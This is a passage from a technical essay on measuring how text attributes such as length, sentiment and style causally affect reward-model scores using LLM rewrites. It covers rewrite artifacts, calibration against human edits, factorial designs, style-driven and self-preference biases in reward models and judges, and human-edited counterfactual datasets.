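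Repeating the whole procedure with a *second rewriter* can detect artifacts that depend on direction, if the two models tend to rewrite differently. If the estimated effect is 0.4 with one rewriter and 0.1 with the other, at least one estimate is biased or the models interpret the instruction differently. The analyst has to read the rewrites to find out which. Agreement is less informative because both models may invent content when they lengthen a text (a later section discusses the writing style that language models share). Each rewriter should do both passes, because using a different model for each pass would add the difference between their styles to every pair.

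The analyst can also look for invented content directly. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used a language model to score original and counterfactual transcripts on qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and to flag made-up figures or false statements. With RATE, the analyst would compare how often flags occur in each direction. If 30% of the longer versions contain invented claims and 2% of the shorter ones do, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_0$ may well differ, although the flags don't show by how much. Scores for the attribute itself would also have caught the "helpful" rewrites that contained no help.

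### Other ways to correct the estimate

**Both versions can start from one neutral text.** The rewriter first makes the response neutral, then produces a positive and a negative version from that text. Both versions go through the rewriter twice, so $e$ cancels. The original label also no longer decides the order, which would have avoided the problem in the bouillabaisse example. This method takes three rewrites per response instead of two. Artifacts that depend on the direction of the rewrite remain, and it isn't clear what a neutral level of helpfulness would be.

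The two versions also need to be about equally far from neutral. Feldman and colleagues have a similar problem when they amplify a feature inside a language model, because the same setting affects some texts more than others. They measure how strongly the concept appears in each finished text instead of relying on the setting. An analyst using rewrites could likewise score both versions with a sentiment classifier.

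**Analysts can adjust for off-target features they have measured.** If the longer versions contain three more factual claims on average, and each claim adds 0.05 points to the reward, the analyst can subtract 0.15 from the estimated effect of length. Another option is *matching*, which compares only texts with similar off-target features. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), a study of how biased messages from users affect a model's answers, matches neutral and biased messages on sentiment, assertiveness, emotional intensity and word count.

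Both approaches need a list of features, which rewriting was supposed to make unnecessary. Adjusting for a numerical summary of the whole text avoids the list, but it brings back the trade-off with overlap described earlier. Feldman and colleagues address this trade-off by first removing information about the attribute from the summary, but that probably wouldn't help with artifacts that depend on direction. If every longer version contains invented facts, removing all traces of length from the summary would tend to remove the traces of those facts too, and the adjustment could no longer account for them.

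**Calibrate on careful human edits.** People rewrite a small random sample of the responses, changing only the attribute and leaving typos and everything else in place. For each response in the sample, let $\eta^i$ be the effect according to the human edit and $\delta^i$ the effect according to RATE. The average gap between them estimates RATE's bias, and the analyst adds it to the RATE estimate for the full dataset:

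$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{cal}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta^i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}}\big(\eta^i - \delta^i\big),$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $m$ the size of the sample. Suppose RATE gives 0.40 on the full dataset. On 100 edited responses, it gives 0.38 and the human edits give 0.25. The corrected estimate is 0.40 − 0.13 = 0.27. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.37, ignoring the much smaller uncertainty from the full dataset.

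Calibration can correct every kind of failure described so far except wrong labels, because it compares RATE with the intended edit regardless of why they differ. It needn't cost much for short texts. At the rates Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton reported for film reviews, 100 edits would cost $65 and take about eight hours. However, the correction depends on the quality of the edits, and an editor who also fixes typos will reintroduce some of the bias.

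## Which attributes cannot be varied alone?

Careful human editing can fix many of a rewriter's mistakes, but no editor can make an answer more correct without changing its claims, so the counterfactual response that the estimate depends on doesn't exist. For some other attributes, that response exists, but writing it requires changing something else to compensate. For others, it would be easy to write, but language models rarely write it.

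### Why attributes come bundled

By definition, an answer's correctness cannot be varied without changing its claims. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a rewrite can make the correct answer, "Canberra", incorrect only by changing the claim, for example to "Sydney".

Detail and length cannot be varied separately, because adding an explanation to an answer also adds words. An editor can restore the original word count by cutting an example, but then the two versions also differ in whether they include that example.

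Rewriters tend to make words longer when they make the tone more formal, but the two attributes can be varied separately. A rewriter asked to make "Thanks for your note, we'll write back soon" more formal may produce "We appreciate your correspondence and will respond at our earliest convenience." But "We thank you for your letter and will reply soon" is also formal, and its words are short. Analysts can usually find out whether two attributes are truly inseparable or just tend to change together by trying to write a few pairs by hand that differ in only one of them.

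RATE doesn't remove the effects of attributes that appear and disappear with the one being studied, such as the long words that come with formality. If the long words add 0.3 to the scores of the formal versions, the estimated effect of formality is 0.3 too high.

Philosophers of causation call an intervention *fat-handed* if it changes several variables at once. Whether the extra changes are errors depends on how a counterfactual response is defined. Reber and colleagues require the two versions of a response to be identical except for the attribute. Srivastava and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual to include the attribute's causal effects on other features. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, the extra length is an error under the first definition and part of the effect under the second.

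### Both versions have to be possible

For rewriting, overlap means that somebody could write both versions of each response. If $V$ is everything about the prompt and response other than the attribute, the condition is

$$0 < P(W=1 \mid V=v) < 1$$

for every $v$ in the dataset. If $V$ includes the claims, correctness fails this condition for every response, because the claims settle whether the answer is correct. If $V$ includes the word count, detail passes for some responses and fails for others. A 200-word answer could contain three facts or eight, but a ten-word answer can't contain eight.

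Gui and Veitch divide a text into a part that depends only on the attribute, a part that depends on both the attribute and other properties, and a part that the attribute doesn't affect. They estimate a *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect of changing the first part while the rest stays the same. In a polite email, "please" might belong to the first part. For correctness, the first part is empty, so there is nothing to change.

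Wibisono and Wang define the question so that overlap holds. They score how strongly each text shows a feature and keep every score between a margin $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. With a margin of 0.1, even the most formal course description has a 10% chance of counting as informal. They also have the user decide in advance which content must stay the same, since an instructor can reword the description of a statistics course but can't change its subject to organic chemistry. An analyst using rewrites can likewise list what the rewriter must preserve, drop the responses that have no acceptable counterpart, and report how many they dropped.

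Even when two attributes can be varied separately, the rewrites in a study may always change them together. Statisticians call the effects of such attributes *aliased*. For example, if every longer version also contains more facts, a 2-point difference in reward could be 2 points from the facts and 0 from the length, or 3 from the facts and −1 from the length. Collecting more pairs of the same kind won't show which is correct.

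### Length is at least three treatments

Making a response longer always changes something else too, because the extra words have to be about something. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the original answer is "Boil it for eight minutes." Each of these versions has 16 words.

| Treatment | Longer version |
|---|---|
| Padding | "When it comes to your egg, what you should do is boil it for eight minutes." |
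| Repetition | "Boil it for eight minutes. It needs eight minutes of boiling, so boil it for eight." |
| New information | "Boil it for eight minutes, or six for a soft yolk, then cool it in water." |

A reward model could reasonably lower the score of a response lengthened with padding or repetition and raise the score of one lengthened with new information. "The effect of length" is therefore incomplete until the analyst specifies what was added. A rewrite can add padding while keeping the facts, their order and the tone, but the prose inevitably becomes less concise. Repetition is easier to isolate because a program can copy sentences. Adding new information always changes the content, so the analyst can only specify which facts to add.

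Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to find out how much of the preference for long answers is really a preference for information. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of *desirability*, which covers things like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and *information mass*, which they measure as conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the answer the prompt leaves open). GPT-4 answered the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark under various prompts, then judged each answer against the one it had given without special instructions. An answer as good as the ordinary one would win 50% of the time.

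When Hu and colleagues repeated GPT-4's ordinary answer three times, the text grew but its information mass didn't, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of unrelated details did much worse than the ordinary ones. So GPT-4 did not prefer longer answers regardless of content. Answers to a prompt asking for comprehensive detail won 65.8% of comparisons, and answers to a prompt asking for brevity won 16.0%. Human judges largely agreed, with win rates of 61.6% for the detailed answers and 10.8% for the concise ones.

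The researchers also asked GPT-4 for answers within five ranges of length.

| Requested words | Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 363.6 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 414.4 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 434.8 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 447.5 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 456.3 | 67.0% |

Length and information mass rise together in every row, so we can't tell from these answers alone which of them GPT-4 rewarded. The fall in the last row suggests that something else got worse, and Hu and colleagues propose that it was consistency. The repeated answers separate length from information, but only by adding repetition, which is itself unattractive.

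Hu and colleagues then compared each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. The concise answers won 28.4% of comparisons and the detailed ones 55.4%, so the gap shrank from 50 percentage points to 27. Length, or attributes that vary with it, therefore accounts for a good part of the original gap. The matching is rough, however, because a 40-word answer could still be compared with a 146-word reference.

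They also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten scored the concise answers lowest and the detailed answers highest. FsfairX, which Reber and colleagues also tested, gave the three types average scores of −1.40, 1.83 and 2.68, respectively. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but a reward model that rewarded only information could produce the same ranking. GPT-4 wrote each answer from scratch with a different prompt, so the answers may also differ in ways other than length and information.

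### Crossing length with information

A *factorial design* separates the effects of two attributes by including every combination of them. Suppose the rewriter produces four versions of each answer, with either three or six facts and either about 80 or about 160 words. Here are invented average scores.

| | Three facts | Six facts | Effect of three more facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 words | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
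| 160 words | 4.0 | 7.0 | +3.0 |
| **Effect of 80 more words** | −1.0 | +0.5 | |

A rewriter told only to make the answer longer would probably turn the short version with three facts into the long one with six. The analyst would then attribute the gain of 7.0 − 5.0 = 2.0 to length, although adding words without adding facts lowers the score by a point. The extra words raise the score only when there are six facts to explain.

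The gain of 2.0 can be divided between length and information in more than one way, so the analyst has to choose which effect to estimate. Adding the facts first gives +1.5 for information and then +0.5 for length, while adding the words first gives −1.0 for length and then +3.0 for information. Averaging the two orders gives +2.25 for information and −0.25 for length. If 80% of the answers in the dataset contain three facts and 20% contain six, the average effect of length is 0.8 × (−1.0) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7.

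*Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) gives a condition that a comparison must meet to avoid aliasing. In simplified notation, let $h_g$ be the weight on version $g$ and $\beta(w_g)$ the contribution of its companion attribute to the score. The condition is

$$\sum_g h_g\,\beta(w_g) = 0.$$

The simple comparison gives a weight of +1 to the long version with six facts and −1 to the short one with three, which leaves $\beta(\text{six}) - \beta(\text{three})$ in the estimate. The factorial comparison gives +½ to each long version and −½ to each short one. Each number of facts then appears once with each sign, so the $\beta$ terms cancel.

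To keep the rewriter's other changes from biasing the comparison, all four versions should start from the same text and go through the rewriter equally often. The analyst should also supply the three extra facts. Otherwise, the rewriter may add different facts to the short and long versions, and the two columns would differ in which facts they contain as well as how many.

The main drawback of crossing attributes is that the number of versions doubles with each one. Crossing seven attributes takes 128 versions per response. At a tenth of a cent each, the versions for 5,000 responses would cost about $640, but nobody could read enough of them to check them. Using a subset of the combinations requires fewer versions but brings some aliasing back. With three attributes, a suitable four of the eight combinations will estimate each attribute's main effect, but each main effect is aliased with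 the interaction between the other two attributes. Some combinations may also be impossible, such as six facts in ten words.

Crossing can even help with correctness if the analyst varies the prompt instead of the response. "Canberra" is the correct answer when the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and "Wellington" is correct when it asks for the capital of New Zealand. Here are invented scores for both answers to both questions.

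| Question | "Canberra" | "Wellington" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Capital of New Zealand? | 4 | 7 | −3 |

The effect of being correct is 4, half the gap between +5 and −3. The average of the two differences, +1, is a preference for the text "Canberra" whatever the question. This calculation assumes that the preference is the same under both questions. Srivastava and colleagues use a related idea when training reward models. They attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie, so that the model learns to ignore differences that don't matter to the question.

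### Six other attributes

**List formatting** is one of the easier attributes to isolate. A clean rewrite keeps every word and changes only the line breaks and bullets. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a sentence naming three benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list, but "improved mood" also changes to "mood elevation". An argument is harder to convert because its meaning depends on words like "because" and "although", which tend to disappear in a list. The rewrite instruction in that study is to make the answer "more structured", which also permits new headings and a different order.

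A rewrite that varied only **complexity** would keep the claims and word count fixed and change the vocabulary and sentence structure. GPT-4o came close in one of the samples from Reber and colleagues, where it changed "made a gift to" into "bestowed a philanthropic gift upon" and the ArmoRM score fell only from 0.1376 to 0.1374. Another response consisted of the name of an energy park in brackets, followed by "potential $65 billion". GPT-4o expanded it into prose that gives the park's acronym and calls it "a monumental initiative", and the score fell from 0.067 to 0.012. Complex writing doesn't require extra facts, so these additions are mostly due to how GPT-4o rewrites text.

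A rewrite that changes only **sentiment** would keep the facts and change how the response evaluates them. This is often possible in film reviews, where the plot is the same whether or not the reviewer liked the film. In factual answers, the positive claim may itself be a fact. One HH-RLHF response lists what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do for a student. GPT-4o's negative version changed this to "unable to", and the ArmoRM score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. RATE counts the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, but the negative version is also factually wrong.

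**Sycophancy** covers two kinds of edit. The first adds praise for the question and leaves the answer alone. This changes little besides the length, which can be controlled for by adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the other version. The second makes the answer agree with the user's opinion. For example, one question in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. An answer that disagrees can't be rewritten to agree without changing its position, so by definition agreement can't be varied separately from the answer's claims. The study's instruction allows both kinds of edit, because it suggests validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language.

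To isolate **confidence**, a rewriter would have to change how certain the answer sounds while keeping its claims and evidence fixed. Changing "The bridge opened in 1932" to "I think the bridge opened in 1932" does this, but it also changes the answer's *calibration*, which is how well its confidence matches its chance of being right. The version without "I think" is better calibrated if the date is right and worse if it is wrong. No edit can change confidence while preserving both accuracy and calibration, so it makes sense to estimate the effect separately for correct and incorrect answers. If the reward model favours calibration, added confidence should raise the reward for correct answers and lower it for incorrect ones. If it favours a confident tone regardless of accuracy, added confidence should raise the reward for both.

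Helpfulness is the hardest of the six attributes to vary alone, because an answer's helpfulness depends on its content, relevance and clarity, and holding those fixed leaves almost nothing to change. HelpSteer's annotators rated correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately from helpfulness, but a rewriter told to change helpfulness can alter any of them. When asked to make a description of the PagerDuty platform less helpful, GPT-4o mainly used simpler words, changing "combines digital signals" to "mixes signals". In a summary of gold prices, it changed the sentiment by calling the weekly gain unimpressive. The estimated effect of helpfulness can't be broken down by how much each component contributed.

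### Choosing what to estimate instead

If an attribute is inseparable by definition, the analyst can narrow it to something a rewriter can change. "More helpful" might become "answers the second half of the question", and "more correct" might become "gives the right date". The conclusion is then narrower too. A reward model that penalizes wrong dates may not penalize wrong arguments, so the analyst may need several such tests.

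When another attribute changes because of the rewriter's habits, an instruction to hold that attribute fixed may be enough. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does this with length when it varies vagueness. The first rewrite turns the response into a broad overview. The second picks the most relevant aspect and discusses it in depth, at "roughly the same length as the vague response". It doesn't need to match the original's length, because RATE compares only the two rewrites. The study's instruction for jargon doesn't limit length, although the researchers wanted those versions to be about equally long too.

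Holding one attribute fixed can force others to change together. At a fixed length, covering more aspects leaves fewer words for each, so the vagueness pairs compare broad, shallow answers with narrow, deep ones. If the vague answers get higher rewards, the pairs can't show whether breadth or lack of depth is the reason. The format may change as well. In a printed example about research on clarification questions, the specific answer is in prose, while the vague one has labelled sections. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with visible structure, this may explain some of its apparent preference for vagueness. The analyst can check for such differences by comparing the average length, number of facts and share of lists in the two sets of rewrites.

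The remaining option is to **report the attributes' combined effect**, which suits attributes that will keep changing together when the reward model is in use. If a chatbot always adds facts when it writes more, the combined gain of 2.0 in the invented example is more useful than the −1.0 for padding. The report should give the exact instruction and the average change in each attribute, such as 80 more words and three more facts. Even so, another rewriter might follow the same instruction with more padding and fewer facts, which could reverse the sign of the estimate.

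## Does a reward model favour the rewriter's own style?

Language models differ in their writing habits. One may open with a summary and use a lot of bold type, while another hedges often and ends by offering more help. These habits make up a model's *style fingerprint*, which a rewriter leaves on every text it edits. Human editors have habits too, but a reward model is itself a modified language model, so it may be related to a language-model rewriter in ways that affect its scores.

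### How a preference could arise

Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was built from Meta's Llama 3.1. If the rewriter is also a Llama model, its phrasing is typical of what that base model would write. Training on preferences might then lead the reward model to give high scores to text that is typical of its base.

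The training data could have the same effect without a shared base. Many preference datasets consist of responses from language models. If GPT-4o wrote some of them and usually won because it was more accurate, the reward model may have learned to reward GPT-4o's phrasing along with its accuracy. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) point out that popular open datasets contain many responses from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They think reward models may also respond to the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but couldn't test this because their method needs word probabilities, which they couldn't get for those models.

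A reward model may favour familiar text regardless of who wrote it. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts the words in a text, so predictable text has low perplexity. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that Wataoka and colleagues found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. If reward models do the same, any rewriter that produces predictable prose will raise the score.

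Finally, developers train chatbots to write what people approve of, and train reward models to predict that approval, so we should expect chatbot text to score well even if the chatbot and the reward model are unrelated. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) used this to detect machine-written text. In a test on creative writing, a randomly chosen GPT-4 text had about a 93% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human one under an ordinary reward model. Some of that advantage may come from quality rather than style, but the result still suggests that rewrites of human film reviews or forum posts often gain points just because a chatbot wrote them.

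### Model-style sensitivity in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to text that is typical of a particular language model. They first measured how probable each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is under language model $m$:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Dividing by the number of bytes makes the values comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. A high value doesn't yet indicate $m$'s style, because simple text is probable under every model. The researchers therefore subtracted the median value for the other models in a panel:

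$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

If a response has a value of −0.50 under one model and a median of −0.60 under the others, the difference is +0.10, so the response is more typical of that model than of the others. This difference was then compared with the reward using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both rank the responses in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

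The panel had ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Twenty-four language models wrote the 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts from real chatbot users. Here are the correlations for six of the panel models, with a reward model's own base in bold.

| Text typical of | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
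| Llama-3.1-8B | **0.11** | **0.19** | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | **0.06** | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | **−0.05** | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

Most of the correlations are weak. Their absolute values average between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model over the full panel. Fein and colleagues square the correlations to get a rough measure of how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with style. This share is about 1% on average and between 4% and 16% for the language models with the strongest correlations.

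All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, including the two built on Llama and the one built on DeBERTa, an older model from neither family. A shared base seems to matter much less. The three Skywork reward models allow a fairly clean comparison because they have different bases but were trained the same way. Their correlations average 0.07 for a reward model's own base and 0.11 for the bases of the other two. If the reward models favoured their own base, the first figure would be higher.

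None of these correlations shows that style causes the higher scores. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may also be more accurate or better organised. The prompts differ as well. If Qwen's text stands out most on easy questions, and answers to easy questions score higher, the correlation could arise without any effect of style. The naive comparison of long and short responses is confounded in the same way. Fein and colleagues got similar results with other averages, length normalisations and panels, so the pattern doesn't depend on the details of the measure, but these checks don't rule out differences in quality.

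A placebo rewrite would come closer to measuring the causal effect. The analyst would have Qwen2.5-7B reword existing responses without changing their content, then measure how much the scores change. If a second language model reworded the same responses, the analyst could see whether Qwen's style scores higher than the second model's.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated more than 100 reward models, does report an effect of lineage. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average, according to Fein and colleagues' summary. Malik and colleagues also warn that a chatbot can turn out much worse if its reward model comes from a different lineage. Fein and colleagues suggest that style sensitivity may be part of the reason. But a constant bonus for the chatbot's style couldn't explain this, because every response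 the chatbot writes during training would get the same bonus, and training depends on which responses score higher than others.

### Evidence from language models used as judges

Most research on whether models favour their own text concerns *judges*, which are chatbots that receive two answers and choose the better one. The results may not carry over to reward models that output a single number. A judge's choice often depends on the order of the answers, which can't affect a reward model that scores each answer separately. A judge can also evaluate text it wrote, whereas a reward model writes nothing and so can only favour the text of related models.

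Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five language models describe products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each of these descriptions and one by a person, and they mostly chose the model-written one. Żatuchin re-analysed the results to see whether each model gave its own text an additional advantage. In his formula, $y_{ij}$ is the share of trials in which model $j$ chose the text by model $i$:

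$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the appeal of model $i$'s text to all five models, $b_j$ is model $j$'s general preference for model-written text, and $\gamma$ is the *own-model premium*. The estimate of $\gamma$ is the average of the five cells in which a model judged its own text, minus the average of the other twenty. For products, that is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013.

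Over all three kinds of description, the premium was 0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The study would almost certainly have detected a premium of 0.05, but it could easily have missed one of 0.02. The models' shared preference for model-written text was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose them in 36%. All five date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

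Some studies in Żatuchin's review found stronger favouritism between related models. In two studies from 2026, judges favoured other models from their own family by between 3 and 12 percentage points. Li and colleagues use the term *preference leakage* for a judge's bias towards a model that belongs to the same family or is related to it by inheritance. A reward model whose training data came from the rewriter's family has a similar relationship to the rewriter. This similarity is a good reason to test reward models for such a bias, but it isn't evidence that they have it.

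Judges can also be biased against their own text. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare their own answers with answers of similar quality by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs. When both answers came from other models, it picked an arbitrarily designated one 43% of the time, so its self-preference score was +0.31 (0.74 − 0.43). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.23. Of the 20 models, eight had positive scores, nine had negative scores and three were close to zero.

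These scores may partly reflect how good or appealing the answers were. If all 20 models favoured LongCat's answers, LongCat would get a high score even if it had no special preference for its own text. Żatuchin's formula avoids this problem because $a_i$ accounts for how much a model's text appeals to all judges. The scores also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which decided which answers were equally good. If they overrated Claude's answers, the supposedly equal answers by other models were actually better, and Claude was right to choose them.

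Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested whether style explains a judge's preference for its own answers. They compared how often a judge chose its own answer with how often a group of other strong models chose it. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style and repeated the comparison.

| Judge | New style | Excess before | Excess after |
|---|---|---|---|
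| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Giving the answers a common style reduced the excess by 30% to 61%. This is encouraging for RATE, which also compares two texts by the same rewriter. But some bias remained in every case, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may explain the rest.

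Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that equalising style can make a judge more likely to favour its own answer. Their judges compared answers to questions about long documents, in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it. But when the judge paraphrased the other answer, so that both were in its style, it became more likely to choose its own wrong answer, presumably because it was now choosing the answer it agreed with.

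RATE could have a similar problem when estimating the effect of length, because the rewriter adds claims to only one of the two versions. A reward model built on a related base model may have learned the same claims, including the false ones, and may score them as correct.

### What a style bonus does to the estimate

If the reward model adds the same bonus to every rewritten text, regardless of how much the rewriter changed, the bonus acts like the constant offset described earlier. It biases the single-rewrite ATT and ATU but cancels in RATE.

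The bonus may instead grow with the amount of rewritten text. Let $f$ be the share of a response's words that the rewriter wrote, and let the bonus be $\lambda f$. If $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_0$ are the average shares in the longer and shorter versions, RATE converges to

$$\tau + \lambda(\bar f_1 - \bar f_0),$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect. The second term is an artifact that depends on the direction of the rewrite, so rewriting twice doesn't remove it.

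Length is especially vulnerable because a shortened text can consist mostly of the original author's words. In an invented example, $\tau = -0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$.

| Original | Rewriter's words in longer version | Rewriter's words in shorter version | Error | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words | 88 of 160 (55%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| 80 words | 80 of 160 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | +0.08 | −0.02 |

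For the long original, the rewriter first deletes half the words and changes 8 of the rest, then adds 80 words to restore the length. For the short original, it first adds 80 words, and 24 of the rewriter's words remain after it shortens the text again. With equal numbers of long and short originals, the RATE estimate of the ATE is +0.03, so the reward model seems to favour length slightly even though length lowers its scores. The single-rewrite estimates would be −0.14 for the long original and +0.10 for the short one. Their average, −0.02, is also wrong but closer to the true effect.

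The error disappears if the rewriter writes the same share of the words in both versions. This is more likely for an attribute like sentiment, since praising a film takes about as many new words as criticising it. The shares are also equal if the rewriter rewords everything in both directions. An instruction to change as little as possible can therefore make this error worse when the attribute is length, although it reduces many other off-target changes.

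An analyst could avoid this problem by starting from responses that the rewriter itself wrote, such as GPT-4o's own answers to the prompts if GPT-4o is the rewriter. The rewriter would then have written all the text in every version. However, the estimate would describe the effect of length on GPT-4o's answers, which may differ from its effect on human text.

It isn't clear which kind of bonus real reward models give, if any. Lee and colleagues trained their detector to score partly rephrased human text between fully human and fully machine-written text. Because they trained it to do this, the ordering doesn't show that ordinary reward models score mixed text the same way.

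An analyst could test whether the style bonus is proportional or constant with a graded placebo, in which the rewriter rewords 25%, 50% or 100% of the sentences in a response without changing its length or content. If the score rises by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the bonus is proportional and $\lambda$ is 0.4. If it rises by 0.4 every time, the bonus is constant and RATE removes it. With a proportional bonus, the analyst can count the rewriter's words in both versions and subtract $\lambda(\bar f_1 - \bar f_0)$ from the estimate. In the invented example, this gives the correct value of −0.1. The correction removes only the style bonus, so any reward for the content of the added words remains in the estimate.

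### Crossing rewriters with reward models

A single rewriter and a single reward model can't show whether a bonus depends on their being related. For that, the analyst needs to run RATE with several rewriters and score every rewrite with several reward models. Żatuchin's formula then applies with small changes:

$$\hat\tau_{km} = \mu + a_k + c_m + \gamma\,[k \text{ related to } m] + e_{km}.$$

Here $\hat\tau_{km}$ is the estimated effect with rewriter $k$ and reward model $m$. Because reward models use different scales, the analyst should first divide each model's scores by their standard deviation. The following estimates of the effect of length are invented.

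| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama rewriter | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Qwen rewriter | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The related pairs average 0.23 and the unrelated pairs 0.18, so $\gamma$ is 0.05. The estimates for the Llama-based reward model are 0.15 higher on average, which suggests that it does favour length more. The estimates from the Llama rewriter are 0.07 higher on average, perhaps because it adds more detail when it lengthens a text. The difference between the reward models would be 0.20 using only the Llama rewriter and 0.10 using only the Qwen rewriter.

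The analyst can use the same rewrites to check whether the bonus for related models is constant, by calculating $\gamma$ separately for the single-rewrite ATT, the single-rewrite ATU and RATE. A constant bonus makes $\gamma$ negative for the ATT, positive for the ATU and zero for RATE. If $\gamma$ clearly differs from zero for RATE too, related pairs have an artifact that the second rewrite doesn't cancel.

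The design can't detect a bonus that every reward model gives to every rewriter, because that would raise all the estimates equally. The results on judges suggest that this shared bonus may be larger than any favouritism between related models. Detecting the shared bonus requires comparing the rewrites with edits by people.

The choice of reward models determines which kind of relatedness the analyst can study. The five that Fein and colleagues used would be a good start. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B have the same base but were trained differently, while the three Skywork models have different bases but were trained the same way. A premium that depends on the base should be similar for the two Llama-based models, and one that depends on the training data should be similar for the three Skywork models.

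Adding models also helps more than adding responses. Żatuchin calculated that a design like that of Laurito and colleagues would have a 66% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 with five models and 200 trials per cell. Increasing the trials to 3,000 per cell raises the chance to 85%, but using eight models with 200 trials per cell does the same with far fewer trials in total. These percentages apply to choices by judges, so they are only a rough guide for reward models.

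None of these researchers has run the crossed design. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o for all their rewrites, Fein and colleagues measured style from word probabilities, and the studies of self-preference tested judges rather than reward models. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Rewriting 1,000 responses twice with each of five rewriters would take 10,000 rewrites and cost about $10 at the price Reber and colleagues paid, and the five reward models are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

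## How well do model-written counterfactuals match human-written ones?

Human edits could reveal most of the errors described so far, including a style bonus that all reward models share. Reber and colleagues' tests with planted correlations can't show whether an estimate of 0.4 is right. For that, an analyst needs pairs of texts known to differ in one attribute. Researchers have built such pairs for text classifiers, so most of the evidence comes from that work.

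### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a large set of human-edited pairs built to test methods for explaining classifiers. It starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowd workers edited the reviews to make one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unstated, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. The originals and edits together total 15,089 texts.

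| Edit | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." | 4 |
| Food negative | "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." | 2 |
| Service positive | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | 5 |

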